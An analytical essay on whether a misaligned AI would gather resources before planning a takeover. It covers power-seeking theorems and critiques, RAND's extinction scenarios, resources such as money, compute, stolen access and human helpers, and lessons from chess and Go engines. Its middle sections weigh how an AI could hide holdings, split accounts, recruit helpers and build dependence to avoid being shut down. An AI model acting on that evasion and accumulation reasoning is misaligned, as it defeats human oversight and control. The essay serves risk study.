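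Thorstad calls the first "premise shifting". The theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, and he thinks this matters mainly as an answer to people who say humans could simply switch off a hostile AI. It doesn't show that an AI would become hostile. The theorems also define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, can seek power in this sense.

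One reply is that the theorems cover agents with arbitrary goals, so an agent could resist shutdown without already intending to disempower anyone. It might copy itself or gather money to protect itself, and this could bring it into conflict with people. That supports the early steps of the accumulate-first argument, where the agent doesn't yet need a takeover plan. It doesn't show that the agent would go on to seek control over everyone, and Turner and colleagues offer only their conjecture for that step.

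The "threat durability" challenge is about counting states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the two-room example with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then make each of its states a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and most agents would choose to do that for ever. Accepting this conclusion means that the danger has an easy fix. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but that means giving up counting states, which the original argument about shutdown relies on.

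The better reply is to accept that raw counts mean little, because a modeller can always split one state into a thousand, and to count outcomes separately only if agents are likely to value them differently. Agents with many different goals would care about differences in the outside world but not among kinds of sheep. The strength of the tendency then depends on a judgement about which outcomes matter, which the theorems can't supply. Tarsney's inclusion avoids counting altogether. An agent outside Dreamland can usually enter it later, so staying out keeps every option in Dreamland and adds more. This fails if the offer to enter is made only once, as in Thorstad's example.

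Thorstad's last challenge, "motivational inertness", is about the swapped goals. An agent acts on the values it has, so it makes no difference to the agent that most rearrangements of those values would lead it to act differently. The rearrangements are usually taken to be values the agent could easily have had, but Thorstad doubts this for any agent that learns its values. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. If he could also blackmail or murder her, more rearrangements of his values would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

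This is his strongest point, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They say their results describe what to expect without prior information, and that designers have some because they try to specify good rewards. Supporters of the accumulate-first argument can answer that it is about an AI whose training has already gone wrong, so its designers' intentions are less of a guide. But misaligned goals are not random. An AI that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned by the usual definitions, and Thorstad notes that the danger requires something much worse, such as an AI that gives human disempowerment far too little weight. Tarsney likewise says he has given no reason to think real systems' goals will be anything like random, but adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be plenty to worry about.

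Thorstad also cites how well language models understand human values. He told the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence against the crudest stories about machines that follow their goals too literally. It's weak evidence about an agent with real access to money or computers, because a chatbot can answer a moral question correctly even if an agent built on it would act badly.

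### When other agents want things too

The results so far involve a single agent. In a project Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is the best reward it could expect if the other players' strategies stayed fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have.

He proved a result about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making its best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, c is 0. If both players always choose rock, either could win every time by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can do better than break even, and the total is 0.

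An AI would therefore find power easy to gain while the people around it were careless, and harder to gain as they used their own opportunities. Stavrianos likewise suggests that power generally becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. But the theorem covers only pure conflict. He suspects that if all players wanted the same thing, their combined POWER would be as high as possible. Tarsney makes a similar point with friends who all defer to one another about pizza toppings, so that each has absolute power over the pizza and none of them loses by it.

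Experiments have tested the cases in between, where agents neither share goals nor directly oppose each other. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two simple programs, a "human" and an "AI", in a maze of 31 squares. The human first learned the best behaviour for each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response, to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour seems fixed by comparison.

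The two programs had independent goals, so one program's goal gave no information about the other's. The experimenters then calculated both programs' POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two values. A negative correlation means that positions that give one program more POWER tend to give the other less.

| | Both can occupy the same square | They block each other |
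|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four versions. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, since both lost options when they stood next to each other and so preferred to keep apart, but it increased the conflict between far-sighted ones. The AI had its highest POWER in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9.

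An earlier experiment in the series, on a grid of nine squares, gave a correlation of about −0.5 when the two programs' goals were independent and a perfect positive correlation when they were identical. For goals in between, the programs' rewards had to correlate at about 0.2 before the conflict disappeared. The experimenters note that this threshold depends on how they mixed the two kinds of goal.

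These results show that conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but not how common it is. Harris and simonsdsuo say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, a small selection from the hundreds of experiments they ran. Part of the conflict comes from how they defined a goal. Each program's reward depended on where both programs stood, so a move by one changed what the other could get even when neither could block the other. If each reward had depended only on that program's own square, the correlation without blocking would have been zero.

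Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's write-up because it treats a reward function as a description of what an agent wants, as much of this work does. Turner now considers this a serious misconception about how AI works. In his view, reward is a signal that shapes a system during training, and the resulting system need not pursue reward at all.

### Detection, coalitions and limited foresight

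In all these models, nobody notices an agent accumulating resources and stops it. Adding this possibility makes accumulation less likely to be the better choice. Suppose a cautious action leaves two outcomes open and a greedy one leaves three others open, but with probability h somebody catches the greedy agent and shuts it down, which is a sixth outcome. If the agent's utilities for the six are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the greedy action is better with probability 0.6 − 0.45h + 0.18h². This probability is 60% with no risk of detection, about 56% when h is 10%, and below half once h passes about 25%. An agent that rates shutdown as the worst possible outcome is more likely to choose the cautious action once h passes about 9%.

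The models also leave out coalitions. Stavrianos allows any number of players, but his measure holds everyone else's strategy fixed while one player improves its own. The others therefore can't join forces against a player that is pulling ahead, as states sometimes do against a rising power. Harris's maze contains only a human and an AI, and the human can't change its behaviour after the AI arrives.

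The agents in these models also have far more foresight than the accumulate-first strategy assumes. Turner's agents always follow the best available course, and Tarsney's know the whole decision tree, including the probability of each chance event. They value open options because they can calculate exactly what each one is worth. An AI that couldn't see a path to control would have to judge more roughly whether taking money or stealing a password was worth the risk, and none of the theorems covers such an agent.

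## Which resources serve many routes to power

The theorems provide little information about what an agent would actually hold. Premise 1, that some resources help on most routes to power, is about particular things such as money, computing power or a set of passwords, so testing it means listing the routes and examining those resources closely.

### Routes that researchers have named

According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), most discussion of extinction risk from AI is rather vague, and there are few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat.

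Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives one of the more specific lists, with eleven entries. Five are things an AI could hold or direct: computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour and social influence. Five are abilities: improving itself, keeping its activities secret, hacking, developing technology, and coordinating with its copies or with other AI systems. The remaining entry is destructive capacity, which covers weapons and attacks on what people need to live.

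Carlsmith describes limits on most of these, partly to show that an AI seeking power won't necessarily get it. A hacking AI has to beat the defences in place at the time. Research can need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. An AI that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to the best organisation with the best tools. He also notes that an AI might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

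His list and the scenarios that other researchers have studied suggest six broad routes:

- **Cyber:** breaking into networks and controlling the machines on them.
- **Economic:** becoming rich, or so useful that others can't do without it.
- **Political:** influencing or capturing a government.
- **Military:** controlling weapons or armed forces.
- **Biological:** releasing a pathogen, or threatening to.
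- **Inside the developer:** steering the company that builds the AI, for example by weakening its monitoring or influencing how it trains later models.

### What RAND's extinction scenarios had in common

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, studied some of the ways AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

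The team judged that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, because some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Pathogens were a more plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to find a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Making the planet too hot to live on would take a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, but the AI would have to organise that production without international monitors catching it.

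An AI would need four things in every scenario:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The fourth is very hard to meet at present. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that once a pathogen had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

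An AI could take over without causing extinction, though, and if it kept people alive and working under its control, it would have much less need to run without them. A commenter on the forum post *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argued that killing everyone would be easier for an AI that had already gained control, and that it would have no reason to hurry. On that view, RAND tested the hardest order of events, in which the AI tries to cause extinction before it has gained control.

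Neither money nor computing power is among the four requirements. Both could help an AI meet the second and third, by paying for equipment or human help, but the study gives no reason to think that any amount of either would be enough. The greenhouse scenario also needs a huge stockpile that is useful for almost nothing else, so an AI that hadn't yet chosen a plan would have no reason to build one.

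### What each resource is worth to an AI

Nobody has measured how well different resources would serve a misaligned AI. The comparison here is a judgement based on Carlsmith's and RAND's lists and on how banks, computer networks and employers ordinarily work.

**Money** can buy servers, software, labour, lobbying and anything else that is for sale. It keeps its value well, losing perhaps a few per cent a year to inflation. But banks record transfers, look for unusual ones, and can freeze an account quickly. Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze if the AI holds the keys itself, but many of the ledgers are public, and exchanges often check who is converting large sums into ordinary money. Carlsmith's examples of problems that people could easily correct include a lab noticing its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down. Although everyone wants money, an AI that earns it by selling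 something may meet less resistance than one that steals it.

**Compute** lets an AI run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems, and it can sell the resulting work. The AI also runs on compute, so if it lost all of it, it would lose everything else too. Rented capacity can't be saved for later, and chips that the AI owned would lose much of their value within several years as better ones appeared. Heavy use shows up in bills and electricity demand. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, while seizing a private data centre would take longer. Carlsmith expects that computing power may be plentiful but still in high demand in an economy that runs on AI, so competition for it is likely to be intense.

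**Access** means passwords, permissions and control of other people's machines. It gives the AI only what those machines control, such as a payroll, an archive of emails or a factory. Access also decays quickly as people change passwords and repair flaws. If a tenth of the stolen passwords that still work fail each month, only about a third are left after ten months. Access is almost invisible until the AI uses it, which tends to leave traces in logs. An owner who knows about an intrusion can usually end it, but may not know how far it went. Carlsmith points out that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate. Criminals and spies look for the same flaws, and a clumsy one can prompt repairs that shut the AI out too.

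**Human allies** can sign contracts, carry boxes, vote and give orders to other people. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways of getting their help. Their loyalty has to be maintained against competing claims from governments, families and firms, and they can change their minds or jobs. The police can arrest them, and employers can dismiss them. Each person who knows the secret can also reveal it. If an AI had twenty such helpers, each with a 1% chance per month of revealing it, the chance that nobody did so in ten months would be about 13%. Helpers who believed they were working for an ordinary company would be safer for the AI but less willing to do anything strange.

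**AI allies** may be copies of the same system or different systems with different goals. Copies should cooperate easily, at least until somebody retrains some of them, and they can do many kinds of office work at once. They may be easy to create, but they need compute to run and compete with paying customers for it. Their messages to one another may pass through systems that the developer monitors. A developer that stops trusting a model can withdraw every copy it hosts on the same day, whereas human conspirators rarely lose all their allies at once.

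**Information** differs from the other resources because the AI can keep a copy of a stolen document even after the owner recovers it. The AI can trade on information, use it to find a way into a network, or blackmail someone with it. A tip about share prices may be worthless in an hour, knowledge of a software flaw is useful until someone fixes it, and knowledge of how to manufacture something can stay useful for decades. Using information often attracts attention, although holding it does not. Rivals can also make it worthless by discovering it themselves.

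**Legal standing and trust** let an AI use the other resources with permission. An AI system generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it has to work through a person or a company. But people may come to trust a reliable agent and give it a budget, passwords and less supervision without any change in the law. This trust can last for years, but one proven theft may end it immediately, and an owner or regulator can withdraw permission at any time. Rival AI products compete for the same trust. An AI also has to be visible to benefit from trust, since people don't delegate work to an agent they have never heard of.

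Stealing small sums therefore risks the trust people place in an AI, so an AI that wants to keep that trust has to pass up most chances to steal. Arguments that list convergent resources tend to leave out this tradeoff between money and trust.

### Resources against routes

The table rates each resource on the six routes. The ratings are judgements based on the same sources, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them. "Central" means the resource could provide much of what the route requires, "helps" means it is useful in support, and "little" means it adds hardly anything.

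| Resource | Cyber | Economic | Political | Military | Biological | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | helps | central | helps | helps | helps | little |
| Compute | central | central | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Access to systems | central | helps | helps | central | helps | central |
| Human allies | helps | helps | central | central | central | helps |
| AI allies | central | central | helps | helps | little | central |
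| Information | central | helps | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Legal standing and trust | little | central | central | helps | helps | central |

Compute, access, human allies and information are useful on all six routes, and money on five. This supports premise 1 in a weak sense, because an AI that gathered any of these would seldom be wasting its time. But a resource can be useful on a route without being central to it, and money is central only to the economic route. An AI inside a developer gains little from a bank account, because it needs permission to change code or training data.

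Access and human allies are the most widely useful resources. At least one of them is central to every route except the economic one. They also resemble RAND's second and third requirements, but this doesn't independently confirm the ratings, which rest partly on RAND's work.

No general resource fills the remaining gaps. Money can pay a scientist or an officer, but it can't guarantee that either will obey an order that horrifies them. Compute can help design something, but making it still takes a laboratory and somebody to work there. A government that an AI controls also needs enough people to accept its orders. These gaps could narrow as automation spreads. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles and weapons to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers. If robots ran most laboratories and armies, access would become central to the biological route, and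 human allies would matter less on both routes.

The table also makes some rows look more flexible than they are. Human allies as a category are useful on every route, but a particular ally may help with only one. A warehouse manager, for example, would be little help in influencing a parliament. The same is true of access, so an agent that collected passwords and allies without a plan could end up with many of them but very few that suited the route it eventually chose.

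### Baldwin and Art on whether power transfers

Political scientists had this argument about states long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin asked why countries with enormous resources so often fail to get their way, as the United States did in Vietnam. He wrote that such a country "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He thought it more useful to say that these countries had the wrong means for the task than to accept the common explanation that they had the means but lacked the skill or will to use them.

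Baldwin argued that an analyst can call something a power resource only after specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. For example, a threat of violence is useless against a masochist. He accepted that some resources work in more situations than others, and expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to work in many. But he held that no political resource works across situations nearly as easily as money buys goods. Some resources even become liabilities in certain situations. For instance, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with a nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

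He applied this to stockpiling. Saving money for an unknown emergency is sensible because the same money can pay a pharmacist, a bank or the tax office. Political power has no equivalent of money, so preparing for one contingency can leave a country less ready for another. A state that prepares for military domination of the world, for example, may find it harder to win people's support. Comparing the accumulate-first strategy to saving therefore works only for what an AI can buy. A secret stock of weapons or stolen passwords might help an AI take a military or cyber route but ruin its chances on one that depends on trust.

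Baldwin also objected that explanations appealing to skill let analysts avoid admitting a mistake. If a country with many soldiers loses, the analyst can always blame its leaders. Supporters of the accumulate-first argument run a similar risk when they say that a clever enough AI could turn any resource into whatever it needed. That may be true at some level of ability, but then the AI's success depends mainly on that ability, and its resources explain very little. Baldwin offered low transferability as a starting assumption, to be revised if evidence contradicted it. His examples are all human, so they leave open how well a much more capable agent could convert one kind of resource into another.

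Robert Art's *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) argued that military force has a much wider reach. *Evaluating the Fungibility of Information Power* (2012), a post from the American defence think tank CNAS, summarises his case that force affects other issues even when nobody fires a shot. The United States gained economically from its ability to protect the Persian Gulf, and Saudi Arabia gave it economic benefits in exchange for physical protection of the ruling family.

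The CNAS post adds that force uses up resources and is a blunt tool, so an invasion can't guarantee that the defeated country will choose a government its conqueror likes. It rates information as less transferable than force. Deception can backfire. Saddam Hussein kept Iran guessing about his unconventional weapons, which contributed to the United States' decision to remove him. Covert operations also depend on conditions that their planners can't create from nothing. The 1953 coup that the United States backed in Iran was possible only because powerful Iranians were receptive to it. Conquerors have also often relied on local allies.

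The two positions are easier to reconcile for an AI than for a state. Art's ripple effects come from protection and threats that other people know about. An AI that hides its holdings can't deter anyone with them, and it can't offer protection without revealing that it has the means. While it is hiding, it is safer to assume, as Baldwin does, that each resource is worth roughly what it can do directly. Ripple effects could become important once the AI is strong enough to act openly, but by then it is already past the most dangerous part of the strategy.

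### Why the easiest resources to convert are easy to cut off

Money is useful for many purposes because strangers accept it, and they accept it because banks and payment firms keep reliable records of who has paid whom. Those firms can also refuse a payment. Rented compute is similarly flexible, since it can run almost any program and the AI can get more of it within minutes. This is possible because a company has already built and maintains the data centre, but that company can also switch the compute off. An AI that wanted to avoid such intermediaries would have to hold things that are harder to convert into other resources, such as its own machines in a rented warehouse or a technical secret that few people would know how to use.

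Baldwin measured a country's dependence on imported oil by what it would have to give up to go without it, not by the price it pays. By that measure, an AI with accounts at ten banks depends very little on any one of them, but if all its copies run on a single company's servers, it depends almost entirely on that company.

Governments already think about rivals in these terms. *Economic Warfare and Military Power*, from the American think tank CSIS, advises the United States to target inputs that an adversary would find hard to replace, and to ask how quickly and cheaply the adversary could adjust. For an AI, this suggests targeting compute before money. An AI whose account is frozen loses the balance but may be able to earn more, whereas one that loses the hardware it runs on and has no copy elsewhere can't earn anything.

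Spreading resources across several accounts can limit an AI's losses, but it also makes an investigation more likely. Suppose each account has a 2% chance per month of attracting one. Over ten months, a single account has about an 18% chance of being investigated. If the AI splits its money between five accounts, the chance that at least one is investigated rises to about 64%. If each investigation stops at the account where it began, the AI still expects to lose about 18% of its money, but it is much less likely to lose all of it. If one investigation leads to the others, splitting the money makes a total loss more than three times as likely. The benefit depends on how well the AI can keep its accounts from being linked, and investigators look for such links when they compare transfers between banks.

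An AI could also try to make its suppliers depend on it. A company whose ordering, payroll and customer service all run through an agent may hesitate to shut it down at the first sign of trouble, or may ask for more proof, while a company that can replace the agent by the end of the week loses little by shutting it down. Building this dependence doesn't risk exposing the AI, since it comes from doing the job well. But it protects only the permissions that go with that job, and the protection weakens as soon as a competitor sells an agent that can do the same work.

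## How chess and Go programs gain advantage without a fixed plan

A chess player who sees no forced win often makes a positional move, such as putting a rook on a file with no pawns in the way, where it will be useful whichever side of the board the fighting reaches. Positional play resembles the accumulate-first strategy, and programs have done it for decades, so we can check how well it works. Their record bears on premise 2, that an agent can recognise moves that gain useful resources without seeing how the sequence ends.

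### Shannon's formula

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) why a chess program has to judge unfinished positions. He estimated that a typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities and a 40-move game about 10^120. A machine that checked a million possible games a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. In Nim, a simpler game where players take matches from piles, a short calculation shows whether a position is won or lost, but Shannon thought that chess would probably never have such a calculation.

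He proposed an approximate evaluation function instead:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which tend to be weak. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. The king has a weight of 200, so no other gain can make up for losing it.

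Suppose White is a pawn down but has 12 more legal moves than Black, and everything else is equal. The formula gives −1 + 0.1 × 12 = +0.2, so a program using it would choose this position over a level one. With only nine more moves, the score would be −0.1, and the program would choose the level position.

Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and he thought any chess principle probably has counterexamples. He wanted the function to measure "long term" advantages, which last for more moves than the program can calculate. His fuller list of terms includes a penalty for pieces that must stay put to guard something. This is close to option value in economics, because a piece that is free to move can still go wherever it is needed later.

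The formula works only in quiet positions. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for only one move, so the score is misleading. Shannon proposed following exchanges and checks until the position settles, and only then applying the formula. An AI that counted resources in a similar way could make the same mistake by counting stolen money that the bank will take back the next day. To avoid this, it would need to work out the replies to each move until the situation settled, though it wouldn't need to foresee the final outcome. In politics or business, that may take a long time.

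Human masters don't see very far ahead either. Shannon quotes the American master Reuben Fine, who called the belief that masters foresee nearly everything "pure fantasy". In one experiment Shannon describes, a master choosing a move considered 44 positions, none more than nine single moves ahead.

### What mobility is worth

Shannon had guessed the weight for mobility. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, tried to measure it from tournament games. In 78 games that ended in a win by the 40th move, the winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and the gap grew as the games went on.

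Eliot Slater analysed 380 games in which neither side had won material by the 20th move. He put the difference in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1 and compared it with the average result, counting a White win as +1 and a Black win as −1. The points lay close to a straight line, result = 0.086 + 1.658 × mobility difference. A difference of 0.1 in White's favour went with an average result of about +0.25, almost as much as the +0.27 for an extra pawn at the same stage.

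Mobility was much worse at predicting single games. By Slater's measure, sorting games at random into wins, draws and losses gave 89 points of error per hundred games. Ranking them by mobility at the 20th move reduced this to 63, and using both mobility and material reduced it to 55. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because players sometimes lose games they should have won. The correlation doesn't show that mobility causes wins, because stronger players may get more mobile pieces and also win for other reasons.

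Slater speculated that in many other games, "from draughts to war", advantage also lies in a difference in mobility. In his measure, taking a move away from the opponent counts as much as gaining one, and checkmate leaves the opponent with none. Turner and colleagues' POWER measures only how well an agent's own options serve it. An AI that followed Slater's rule would try to narrow people's choices as well as widen its own, and people are likely to notice that.

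An experiment by Beal and Smith, described in Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, gives further evidence that mobility matters. They made a chess program score positions at random, and it still played better the further ahead it looked. Mobility offers a natural explanation. Suppose White looks at each of its moves and every Black reply, gives each resulting position a random score between 0 and 1, and assumes that Black will pick the lowest. If Black has 30 replies, the lowest score averages about 0.03. If Black has only five, it averages about 0.17. So White tends to choose moves that leave Black with few replies, although the program has no rule about mobility.

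Some programs rely on very little else. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, an engine named OliThink evaluates positions only by material and mobility.

Go players have a related idea called aji, the Japanese word for taste. A few stones that look dead may still offer several continuations, such as a threat to connect to a neighbouring group or to live in the corner. A strong player often leaves these unplayed, because playing one too early usually forces the opponent to reply in a way that removes the others, and the player may not yet know which will be most useful. If a fight later starts nearby, one of them may decide it. But the opponent can see these possibilities on the board and use a move to remove them all. A misaligned AI that left an unused password in place would have an advantage over the Go player, because its opponents might not know there was anything to remove.

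### Adding search to evaluation

Strong programs combine evaluation with search. Shannon's program would list its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a certain depth, and score the positions at the end. It would then choose the move with the best score, assuming the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. Programmers call this procedure minimax. A later refinement, alpha-beta search, saves time by skipping lines that can't change the choice.

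IBM's Deep Blue used this approach when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and so did early versions of the engine Stockfish. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) explains that programmers wrote these engines' evaluation functions by hand, and that the programmers' chess knowledge eventually limited the engines' strength.

DeepMind's AlphaZero removed that limit. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, and a neural network learned from the results which positions tend to win. AlphaZero combined this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that look best so far. It beat Stockfish in 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about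 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so better judgement of positions made up for examining nearly 900 times fewer.

Stockfish later adopted a small neural network for evaluation and kept its alpha-beta search. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both from one computer chess list.

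Chess and Go programs are good evidence that an agent can learn what general advantage is worth without anyone telling it, which supports the accumulate-first argument. But the best programs still look ahead. They can do this because they know exactly which positions each move leads to, whereas nobody has an equally exact model of how a government or a bank will respond.

### How strong a network is without search

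Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program could play chess using judgement alone. They used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict those 15 billion estimates. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest. Almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, so the network can't simply have memorised the answers.

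They used Elo ratings to compare it with other programs in a tournament. A rating lead of 400 means the stronger player should score about 91% of the points.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, evaluation network only | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
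| Leela, evaluation network only | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per move | 2935 | 100.0% |

Adding search to Leela raised its rating by 440 points, so the version with search should score about 93% against the version without it. A program can play very well using evaluation alone, but it loses heavily to one that combines the same evaluation with a modest amount of look-ahead.

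Against people playing fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think that label overstates the evidence, because ratings on such sites run well above those from over-the-board play and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments. In the forum discussion *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, one of the network's developers replied that it had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in fast games. Both sides may be right, since fast games leave people little time to calculate, which favours a program that relies on instant judgement.

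A program that plays without search may still rely on planning done earlier. The network that Ruoss and colleagues built learned from Stockfish's scores, which came from searching each position. Leela's network learns partly by copying the choices made by Leela's search. In both cases, training used the results of search to produce a network that can judge positions quickly without searching.

There is also evidence that such networks look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of Leela that proposes moves. They selected about 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. They then altered the information the network had stored about individual squares. Its choice of first move suffered unusually when they did this for the square where the player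 would move after the opponent's reply. In one layer, the average effect was enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A simple statistical tool could also predict that later move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for difficult puzzles, and what they found covers just a few moves. Even so, supporters of the accumulate-first argument can't cite networks that play without search as proof that an agent can do without foresight, because training may have given those networks some foresight that nobody programmed.

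This look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles for which one of Leela's middle layers had the winning move but the final output didn't, even though the look-ahead was working normally. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

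Quiet moves that improve a position are usually good, so the network learned to prefer them even when it had a win available. An AI that had learned to generally prefer gathering resources safely might similarly pass up its best chance to take control. Miłosz and colleagues found the reverse problem when they trained a version of Leela's network only on puzzles. It became much better at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in ordinary play. Building an advantage and finishing a game seem to be partly separate skills, which matters for premise 5, that the AI can turn its resources into control.

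### Changing plans at every move

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had trouble finishing games for another reason. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the network could not tell them apart. It also had no record of its own earlier moves. In a completely winning position, it might start one route to checkmate, switch to another on the next move and then switch back. Each extra move added a small chance of a mistake, and the program sometimes drew or lost. To address this, the developers let Stockfish choose among the winning moves. Their program could gain an overwhelming advantage without a plan, but it needed help from a program that searched ahead to turn that advantage into a win reliably.

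Participants in an online forum discussed whether an AI takeover would happen without a fixed plan. One of them, who doesn't play chess, had heard that people can recognise a chess program by how often it changes its apparent plan. Humans need a simple grand strategy to coordinate around, such as an invasion of northern France, but an AI with a much larger working memory might pursue a thousand plans at once.

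Another person replied that this assumes AI agents can plan with little effort. They said language-model agents were especially weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when plans went wrong, so the first AIs able to threaten humanity might plan less than people do. A third participant agreed that weak AIs would make the first attempts, and perhaps even the first successful one. But they thought a strong AI could run separate plans for each country, since many of the plans wouldn't interfere with one another. Within one country, it could secretly advise every candidate to lead a group, so that it would benefit no matter who won.

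The chess comparison is weaker support for pursuing a thousand plans than it seems. An engine considers many lines but plays only one move at a time, and considering a line takes only time. When it drops an attack, it can still use the pieces for something else. An AI that drops a plan in the real world may leave behind a helper who knows too much or an account that somebody will eventually examine. If an AI ran 100 plans, each with a 0.1% chance per month of exposure, it would have only about a 37% chance of keeping them all hidden for ten months. It could keep most of its plans as calculations, as an engine does, but then it would gain resources in far fewer ways.

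### Opponents who look for blind spots

An evaluation that is excellent on average can still be badly wrong in particular positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit, and it trained against that fixed opponent instead of against itself.

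The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to surround a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to protect in time. This attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human, and 72% when it searched 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

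The attackers are poor Go players, and amateurs can beat them. Human experts can also learn the ring attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's estimates of which groups are safe had been right in almost all its games against itself, but those games rarely if ever tested the estimates on rings.

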